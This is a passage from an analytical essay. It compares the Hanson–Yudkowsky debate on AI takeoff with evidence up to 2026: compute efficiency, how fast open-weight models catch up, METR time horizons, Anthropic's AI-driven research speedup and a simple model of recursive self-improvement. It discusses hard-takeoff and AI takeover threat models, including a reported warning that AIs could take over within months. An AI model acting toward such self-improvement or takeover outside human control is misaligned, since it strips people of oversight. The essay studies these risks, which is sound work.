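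This pattern weakens the case for building advanced AI on a desktop computer. Taken at face value, a 6-fold yearly reduction in the computing needed for training, continued for about ten years from 2023, would let a 2008 desktop train an equal of GPT-4 in a year. But if the best known methods lose most of their advantage at small scale, nobody can simply extend the trend down to a desktop. This dependence on scale also makes a takeoff on fixed hardware harder, since an AI that found a better method might still need a much bigger computer to benefit from it.

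The study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so its 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating curves across five powers of ten, which is a serious weakness. The study also leaves out better data and post-training, so it can't settle how many small improvements matter in a modern system.

### Learning with and without human examples

AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a good enough design can do without human knowledge. DeepMind's program, published in October 2017, started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky said at the time that his position had been "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and that events seemed to support it. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence because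 he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much knowledge.

Hanson's reply seems right. Go has complete rules, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear. 1a3orn argued that developers could not repeat the feat in StarCraft II and Dota 2, video games with hidden information and far more complex choices. This claim holds for DeepMind's StarCraft program, which began by imitating people. But OpenAI's Dota program learned from scratch by playing against itself, though people designed its rewards.

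By contrast, developers trained the systems with the broadest abilities, GPT-4 and its rivals, on a large share of everything people have written. Google's PaLM 2 technical report lists 18 contributors for data, more than for the model's design. In 2011 Hanson said that people with better-designed brains, left in a forest without our culture, would still lose to the rest of us. The success of language models fits that view of knowledge much better than AlphaGo Zero's success does.

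Even so, Hanson did not foresee how AI would acquire the knowledge. In 2008 he dismissed the combination of raw data and the right mathematical design as "pure fantasy", but a transformer trained on trillions of words is much closer to that than to Cyc. The raw data was human writing, though, which already contained the content he cared about.

Since 2025, AI progress has relied a little more on learning without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had applied this method to a model already trained on text, without showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier of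 AI ability after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that ability had grown about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The first reasoning models appeared some months after April, so they can't fully explain the faster growth.

So far, reinforcement learning has built on human text without replacing it. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and companies pay heavily for practice tasks with reliable checks. People increasingly contribute tasks rather than solutions. Hanson's claim that AI would need a large inheritance of human knowledge has partly held up, since every general system so far has needed one, though not in the hand-organised form he favoured. Yudkowsky's opposite claim has held up for Go and a few similar problems. An AI that was trained with no human writing and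 became as versatile as a language model would completely change this assessment.

### Vinge's logarithm

In a 2005 scenario by Vinge, the Singularity never happens because the "maximum possible effectiveness" of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory. One symptom he expected of this limit was software too weak to support radical new research on hardware.

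If the software stays the same, Ho's equation has exactly this form, with ability proportional to the logarithm of training compute. Multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 to a model's score, however much it used before. Raising GPT-4's score to GPT-5's through compute alone would take about 500 times as much.

But the result depends on what counts as effectiveness. Ho and colleagues also related their scores to time horizons, the length of task in skilled-human working time that an AI completes at a given success rate. They found that

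time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

Substituting the first equation into this one makes the time horizon proportional to *F* raised to the power 0.62, so ten times as much compute gives tasks about four times as long. Returns still diminish, but much less sharply than with a logarithm. The combined formula is only approximate, since it joins two fits, one of which uses only LLaMA models. Test scores are not obviously a better measure than task length, which an employer would probably care about more.

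Vinge's law has therefore partly held up. It describes benchmark scores well for a fixed way of building AI, but better methods have kept raising what the same hardware can do, and nobody knows the maximum. The stagnation he feared has not happened, because developers have multiplied their compute year after year, and the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line. If the supply of chips or electricity grew more slowly, the gains from added compute would slow too.

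In "Hard Takeoff" (2008), Yudkowsky denied that steady gains on the way to human intelligence would take exponentially more computing power. He argued that only a "stupid algorithm" needs that. He contrasted Deep Blue, which searched through chess positions by brute force, with human players, whose ranking seems to rise steadily with study. He also wouldn't fear Cyc running on a computer the size of the Moon. Judged by benchmark scores, today's language models fit his description of a stupid algorithm, yet they have advanced further than any of the cleverer ones. Judged by time horizons, they fall somewhere between the two kinds of algorithm.

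### Broad, uneven and opaque

Wallace thought of intelligence as a set of separate tools that no single level could describe. Ho's scale allows a direct test of this view, because it assigns each model a single level that can be compared with its benchmark scores. The level predicts those scores quite well, explaining about 81% of the variation on average across benchmarks with more than 40 results. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at general knowledge too, which Wallace's view gives no reason to expect.

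The variation that the single number doesn't explain follows a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An earlier analysis of largely the same data found that a second number, which its author named "Claudiness", accounts for much of the remaining variation.

The unevenness is far more striking when AI is compared with people, and Wallace was largely right about this. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues ranked among the hardest for AI in 2025 included research-level mathematics, which nearly everyone fails at, and a test of predicting which bucket a rolling ball will land in, which people find easy.

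But engineers did have a practical reason to build AI with broad abilities, contrary to what Wallace thought. A single model trained on varied text could translate, program and answer legal questions for less than the cost of building a separate tool for each. It is not yet known whether the most advanced AI will ever cover the full range of human abilities.

Yudkowsky expected more breadth from AI than Wallace did, but he has since claimed more credit for this than he can easily document. In a later discussion he recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and took GPT-3 as proof that even simple designs generalise widely. 1a3orn searched the volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did remark in 2008 that an AI biologist could learn other jobs, which is a prediction about breadth but not about whether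 the design would be simple.

Wallace wrongly predicted that developers would confine black-box methods to isolated modules. The central part of a modern system is a neural network with billions of parameters, and its developers can explain only fragments of what it does. The parts people understand, such as calculators, search engines and ordinary program code, are supporting tools that the network calls. Developers have improved these systems by adding compute, data and practice tasks and measuring the results, which doesn't require knowing how the network works inside. Wallace had dismissed the question of Friendly AI partly because he expected people to understand what they built, so the failed prediction also weakens that argument.

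## Whether improvements stayed with one project or spread

Hanson expected AI projects to share most of their gains, while Yudkowsky expected each project to keep its own, which would make a local takeoff more likely. So far events have gone much more as Hanson expected, although a few companies remain ahead despite the sharing. Developers don't have to understand a neural network to copy it, adapt it or train another network to imitate it.

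### A common design

Yudkowsky saw such different designs at conferences on general AI in 2008 that he thought it would take "an immense amount of work" just to give two of them a language for exchanging facts (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson expected the field to settle on a standard.

Nine years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, which they had designed for translation. Other developers soon used it for speech, images and protein structures, and it replaced most competing designs. An improvement to the transformer made for one of these fields now often helps in the others.

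Yudkowsky also expected sharing to get harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, at least until they were very advanced. By 2011 he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his overall view. Developers now routinely take a network someone else trained and adapt it to a new task. They can even merge two image generators by averaging their parameters and still get sensible pictures.

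Averaging two networks works when both were adapted from the same original. Transformers trained separately store similar knowledge in different places, so averaging them usually produces nonsense. Yudkowsky was therefore right that two AIs could each form a concept of an apple that the other couldn't read. This matters less than he thought, because one language model can learn facts from English text that another writes.

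### How gains reach other projects

Gains spread through published research, downloadable models, the outputs of rival models, people who change jobs, and chips that many developers buy from the same supplier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these transfers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

Copying can be quick even when the original developer reveals little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

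Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers ability more directly. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on a standard mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output were enough for this kind of training.

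Leading companies complain that rivals distill their models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Google has made a similar complaint about its Gemini model, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one party prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times. Distillation is an awkward example of the trade Hanson had in mind, because a company that sells its model's answers also sells training material to its competitors.

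Some of these transfers also help the leaders. Researchers move from poorer companies to richer ones as well as the reverse, and a rich company can read a poorer one's papers and download its models. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but probably wouldn't remove it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a useful measure of whether improvements spread, because anyone can download and build on them. Epoch AI compares them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months from January to late May 2026.

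This test is lenient because it treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled results. Requiring a higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, but the gap in index points has barely changed. Epoch AI put it at about 7 points then and at 8 (90% interval 7 to 11) in 2026.

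Most other tests give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, evaluated one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability, and The Decoder reported the results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two tests from autumn 2026, one of hacking ability and one of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

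| Source and test | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's hacking tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
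| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general index probably overstates how good open-weight models are, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private ones may overstate the gap somewhat, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance. Six to eight months is probably a better estimate of the gap in 2026 than four.

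Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking". AISI's hacking results support this claim, but Epoch AI's general index doesn't. Even so, abilities that only a few companies have soon spread. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier.

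### Who has held the lead

Leads on the index have also become shorter. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Some changes of leader mean very little, because any higher score counts as a new lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide.

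The count also tracks individual models, and companies have led for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, so OpenAI led for 194 straight days, from September 2024 to March 2025. On the same scores, OpenAI also appears to have led from December 2025 until at least June 2026.

Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 onwards, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Hanson predicted that developers would converge on standards and share content, and they have. No project has got vastly ahead, but the sharing has not been enough to let most of the world's developers compete for first place.

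### What a few companies keep to themselves

Money is the most obvious advantage one project can hold over others. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Google controls the most AI computing power, largely through chips it designed itself.

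AI companies use most of this computing power for experiments, so spending more also helps them find new methods. Many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Yudkowsky was partly right, but for a different reason from the one he gave. A company keeps its lead mainly because rivals can't afford the same experiments. Rivals' inability to use the results matters much less.

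Secrecy adds to the advantage. Google published the transformer in full, whereas OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. Companies that favor openness can also change course. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights. But DeepSeek's success with R1 led several Chinese developers to start releasing open-weight models.

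Companies can also delay selling their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners were using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing alone doesn't prove that Mythos was responsible, but it suggests how useful early access can be.

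AISI sees a benefit in such delays because they give defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The delays also make sharing harder to measure, because the Capabilities Index ranks only models with enough public results and can miss a company's strongest model.

Observers disagree about how much closed models' remaining lead is worth. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rise. Both views can be right if customers pay most for tasks that only the newest models can do.

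### The wider economy

Hanson's forecast of faster economic growth needs a separate test, because AI companies could share every idea without the world economy speeding up. A survey of over 2,000 Americans, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, found that half of employed AI users use AI for work. This figure excludes workers who don't use AI, and it doesn't show how much more people produce with it.

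AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, which is remarkable for such a young company but less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue understates what customers gain, since people buy a tool only if they expect it to be worth more than its price, but the gain would have to be many times the revenue to show clearly in world growth.

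No new growth mode is visible in 2026. World output is still growing by roughly 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years, compared with the 15 years Hanson gave in 1998. Even a strong rise in productivity would not necessarily mean a new mode had begun. American productivity growth roughly doubled to about 3% a year between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, then fell back.

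Hanson expected growth to take off only once machines could do nearly all human work. They can't yet, so these figures don't test his forecast of a new growth mode.

### Whether sharing would survive a takeoff

Sharing improvements before a takeoff makes a local takeoff less likely, because several companies with similar chips, methods and staff would probably approach the critical stage at about the same time. It also removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting improvements to stay with one project. He wrote that they "definitely" would if AI projects still had "completely incommensurable architectures" when the takeoff began, but on present trends their architectures won't be that different.

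A defender of a hard takeoff can answer that improvements spread between companies far too slowly to matter. A seven-week lead is nearly 1,200 hours, about twelve times as long as the hard takeoff Vinge described. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's method might still need three months to train a model with it. People also need time to hire someone or read a paper. People still arrange nearly all the sharing, and a project could stop selling access to its model during a takeoff.

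How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving. If its ability doubles every *d* weeks and its nearest rival stays *T* weeks behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If a project is seven weeks ahead of a rival and each project's ability doubles every year, the leader is about 10% more capable. If ability doubles every week, the leader is 128 times as capable. A lead of a few weeks could therefore be a minor commercial advantage before a takeoff but a decisive one during it.

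But this answer assumes a fast takeoff, which Hanson and others dispute. If a takeoff lasted two years, rivals would have time to copy methods, train new models and buy more chips. The lag might also shrink as AI does more of the work of catching up, and a rival that stole the leader's weights could close most of the gap as soon as it had the model running. However, the lag could grow even in a slow takeoff if AI sped up its own developers' research much more than everyone else's.

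## How fast AI has improved, and how far it now speeds up its own development

A hard takeoff requires AI that can do AI research extraordinarily fast. By late 2026 the leading companies had handed a large part of that research to AI, and an outside investigation found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the general kind of feedback loop Yudkowsky described in 2008, but making two years of progress in one year is far slower than a takeoff in 100 hours.

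### Time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, several times each, and fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the AI succeeds half the time. If β is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

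In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first four rows below come from those estimates, and METR added the other two models later.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
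| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Few technologies have improved so quickly, but even if horizons doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, they would not reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, until mid-2028.

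The individual estimates are uncertain. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. It also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then, so the last row of the table is little more than a lower bound.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work hard, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the code would often have been faster. The AI did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged its work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

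METR tried to fix some of this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on skills that matter for AI research. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

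### The capabilities index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. GPT-4 scores 125.8, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, 167. The best score rose by nine or ten points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by about sixteen a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year. On this measure, progress among public models sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

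An index point has no natural meaning, so a straight line on the index supports only limited conclusions. Under Ho and colleagues' formula relating benchmark scores to time horizons, steady gains in scores correspond to exponential gains in time horizons, so the same three years of progress can look gradual or explosive depending on the scale.

### Precursors and the human range

Vinge defined a hard takeoff as one "without obvious precursors". That no longer fits AI as people are building it. A takeoff starting from where AI stood in late 2026 would have had many precursors, including years of rising test scores and published estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. These signs don't mean the transition itself will be slow, since Fermi's pile also showed clear signs that it was approaching the threshold.

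Yudkowsky's claim that human ability spans a narrow range fits recent AI better than older programs. Chess programs took about thirty years to cross that range, from Mac Hack VI playing in amateur tournaments in 1967 to Deep Blue beating Kasparov in 1997. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, describes a test in which the company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The average was three times as fast for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 52 times as fast for Mythos Preview eleven months later.

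The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, as Anthropic acknowledges. Even so, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better in under a year. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bugs from public software projects, models went from solving a few per cent of the problems to reaching the test's practical ceiling in two years.

The growth in time horizons doesn't add support for the claim. A competent programmer can do both four-minute and twelve-hour tasks, so an AI that progresses from the first to the second hasn't gone from "village idiot" to Einstein. AI has also been crossing the human range at different times for different skills. Yudkowsky's version was alarming because it had a machine becoming cleverer than everyone at everything within a few months, and nobody has seen that happen.

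### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff again, this time with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano thought someone would build an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before anyone built one that was great at it. He expected many companies to be competing by then and to put the mediocre AI to profitable use, so growth would speed up over years. Under a test he had proposed in 2018, takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

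Yudkowsky answered much as he had answered Hanson. The step from chimpanzees to humans had not looked gradual, and he expected AI to have a similar threshold that investors would not anticipate. He also doubted that much could be learned from world output, since regulation and slow institutions could keep very capable AI out of most of the economy until the end.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they disagreed mainly about events close to a takeoff. One of the few questions they found was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35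 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. Neither model was public, but Yudkowsky had said in advance that this should not matter.

Yudkowsky won, but the result is only modest evidence for his general view. He had thought gold about twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer should double the odds they gave his view against Christiano's. Both men had thought gold unlikely. The advance was also fairly small, since a DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier, though with far more time than contestants get. Christiano had separately given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of a contest by 2025, and neither model could solve the sixth problem, the hardest.

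AI has since moved well beyond school contests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds, AI has helped solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for over 160 years, though in a field where answers are unusually easy to check.

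By November 2026 Christiano was much more worried about speed. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. He had earlier expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. Output is growing at roughly 3% a year, so if AI doubled it within a single year before the end of the decade, that might well happen without the four-year doubling first, which would make the takeoff fast by his own definition.

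### How much of the work AI does

Most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic published internal figures in June 2026, followed in September by an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Every figure in the table is self-reported, and a Claude model did the judging for the last three rows.

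| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times the 2024 level (spring 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Claude suggests a better next step than a researcher who took a wrong turn | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
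| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows why the rise is hard to interpret. If engineers used to spend half their time on things other than writing code, and every piece of code still needs as much of this other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now produce a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing. The second explanation fits Anthropic's example of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which an engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

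Research is harder to hand over to AI than engineering. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between what the weak model achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with computing that cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

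The fourth row of the table covers only 129 moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher went wrong at one decision in ten, those two rates would make Claude's suggestion better about a quarter of the time overall, which would make it useful as a colleague but not good enough to put in charge.

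OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration*, on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

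Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable in real work than on tests like METR's. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. This is a serious objection to predicting the date of a takeoff by extending METR's trend into 2028. The data is a weaker measure of the AI itself, because people give a better assistant harder and vaguer jobs, so its success rate can stay level while it improves. Naam also used little if any data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparably detailed figures.

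### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen people and saw results for unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading of these figures, AI alone had raised the pace by about 70%.

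This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details might have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models.

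Even the part METR could publish depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR thought the figures for Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also conceded that growth before late 2025 might have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers easily checked tasks.

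The 1.4 figure and secrecy about new models both help explain why Epoch AI's index shows no clear acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that anyone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The three newest models in METR's data finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had released none of them.

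Anthropic's own estimates were lower, at least in public. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a fuller version, shared with METR but not published, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. In September, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, that it had found no sustained doubling of pace. According to Mowshowitz, the speedup estimate was at least 1.5 in that card and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

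The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls in October, those using the strongest internal model thought they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample, its framing and its reliance on people's estimates of their own gains, which tend to be poor. Even if employees are right about their own speed, their company's models could be improving only twice as fast,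 because research needs more than labour.

### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows what a takeoff in hours would require. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on fixed hardware, and let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose that each doubling of *E* produces *r* doublings of *S*:

*S* ∝ *E*^*r*.

To double *S*, total effort then has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling. The time for a doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

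2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

When *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, and less time if it is above 1. The table shows how long ten doublings take, which would make software about a thousand times as good.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes three months | Longest first doubling if ten are to fit into 100 hours |
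|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years | 4 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 16 hours |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 30 hours |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months | 40 hours |

Three months is a reasonable starting value for the first doubling, because Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly saving in training compute amounts to a doubling about every three and a half months. With that start, even a very favourable *r* gives a takeoff of many months, which could still transform the world faster than most governments can pass a law. But to fit ten doublings into 100 hours at *r* = 2, the first has to take about 30 hours, which is some seventy times as fast as three months. A high *r* makes growth accelerate but doesn't determine the initial speed, so Vinge's hard takeoff requires AI to be far faster than today's research organisations on the day it takes over from them.

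Going beyond ten doublings would add little time. At *r* = 2, with a first doubling of 30 hours, infinitely many doublings would take about 103 hours. No real system can double infinitely many times, so *r* has to fall at some point, and nobody knows when.

The present value of *r* is also uncertain. In 2024, researchers connected with Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI, with a central estimate of 1.2. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes three months, the first ten would take eight months in total at the top of that range and about 4,500 years at the bottom. Using a more detailed model, Davidson and Houlden thought it more likely than not that automated research would compress three years of AI progress into one, and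 gave about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one.

*r* is hard to measure because AI companies have increased their research staff, experiments and training runs at the same time, which makes it very difficult to tell which of them produced the gains.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats research as pure labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and an AI that rewrites its own software doesn't get more chips by doing so. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a common assumption from economics, that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If the computing power stays fixed, progress then rises with the square root of labour. In the feedback model, this changes the factor for each doubling to

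2^(1/*r* − 1/2),

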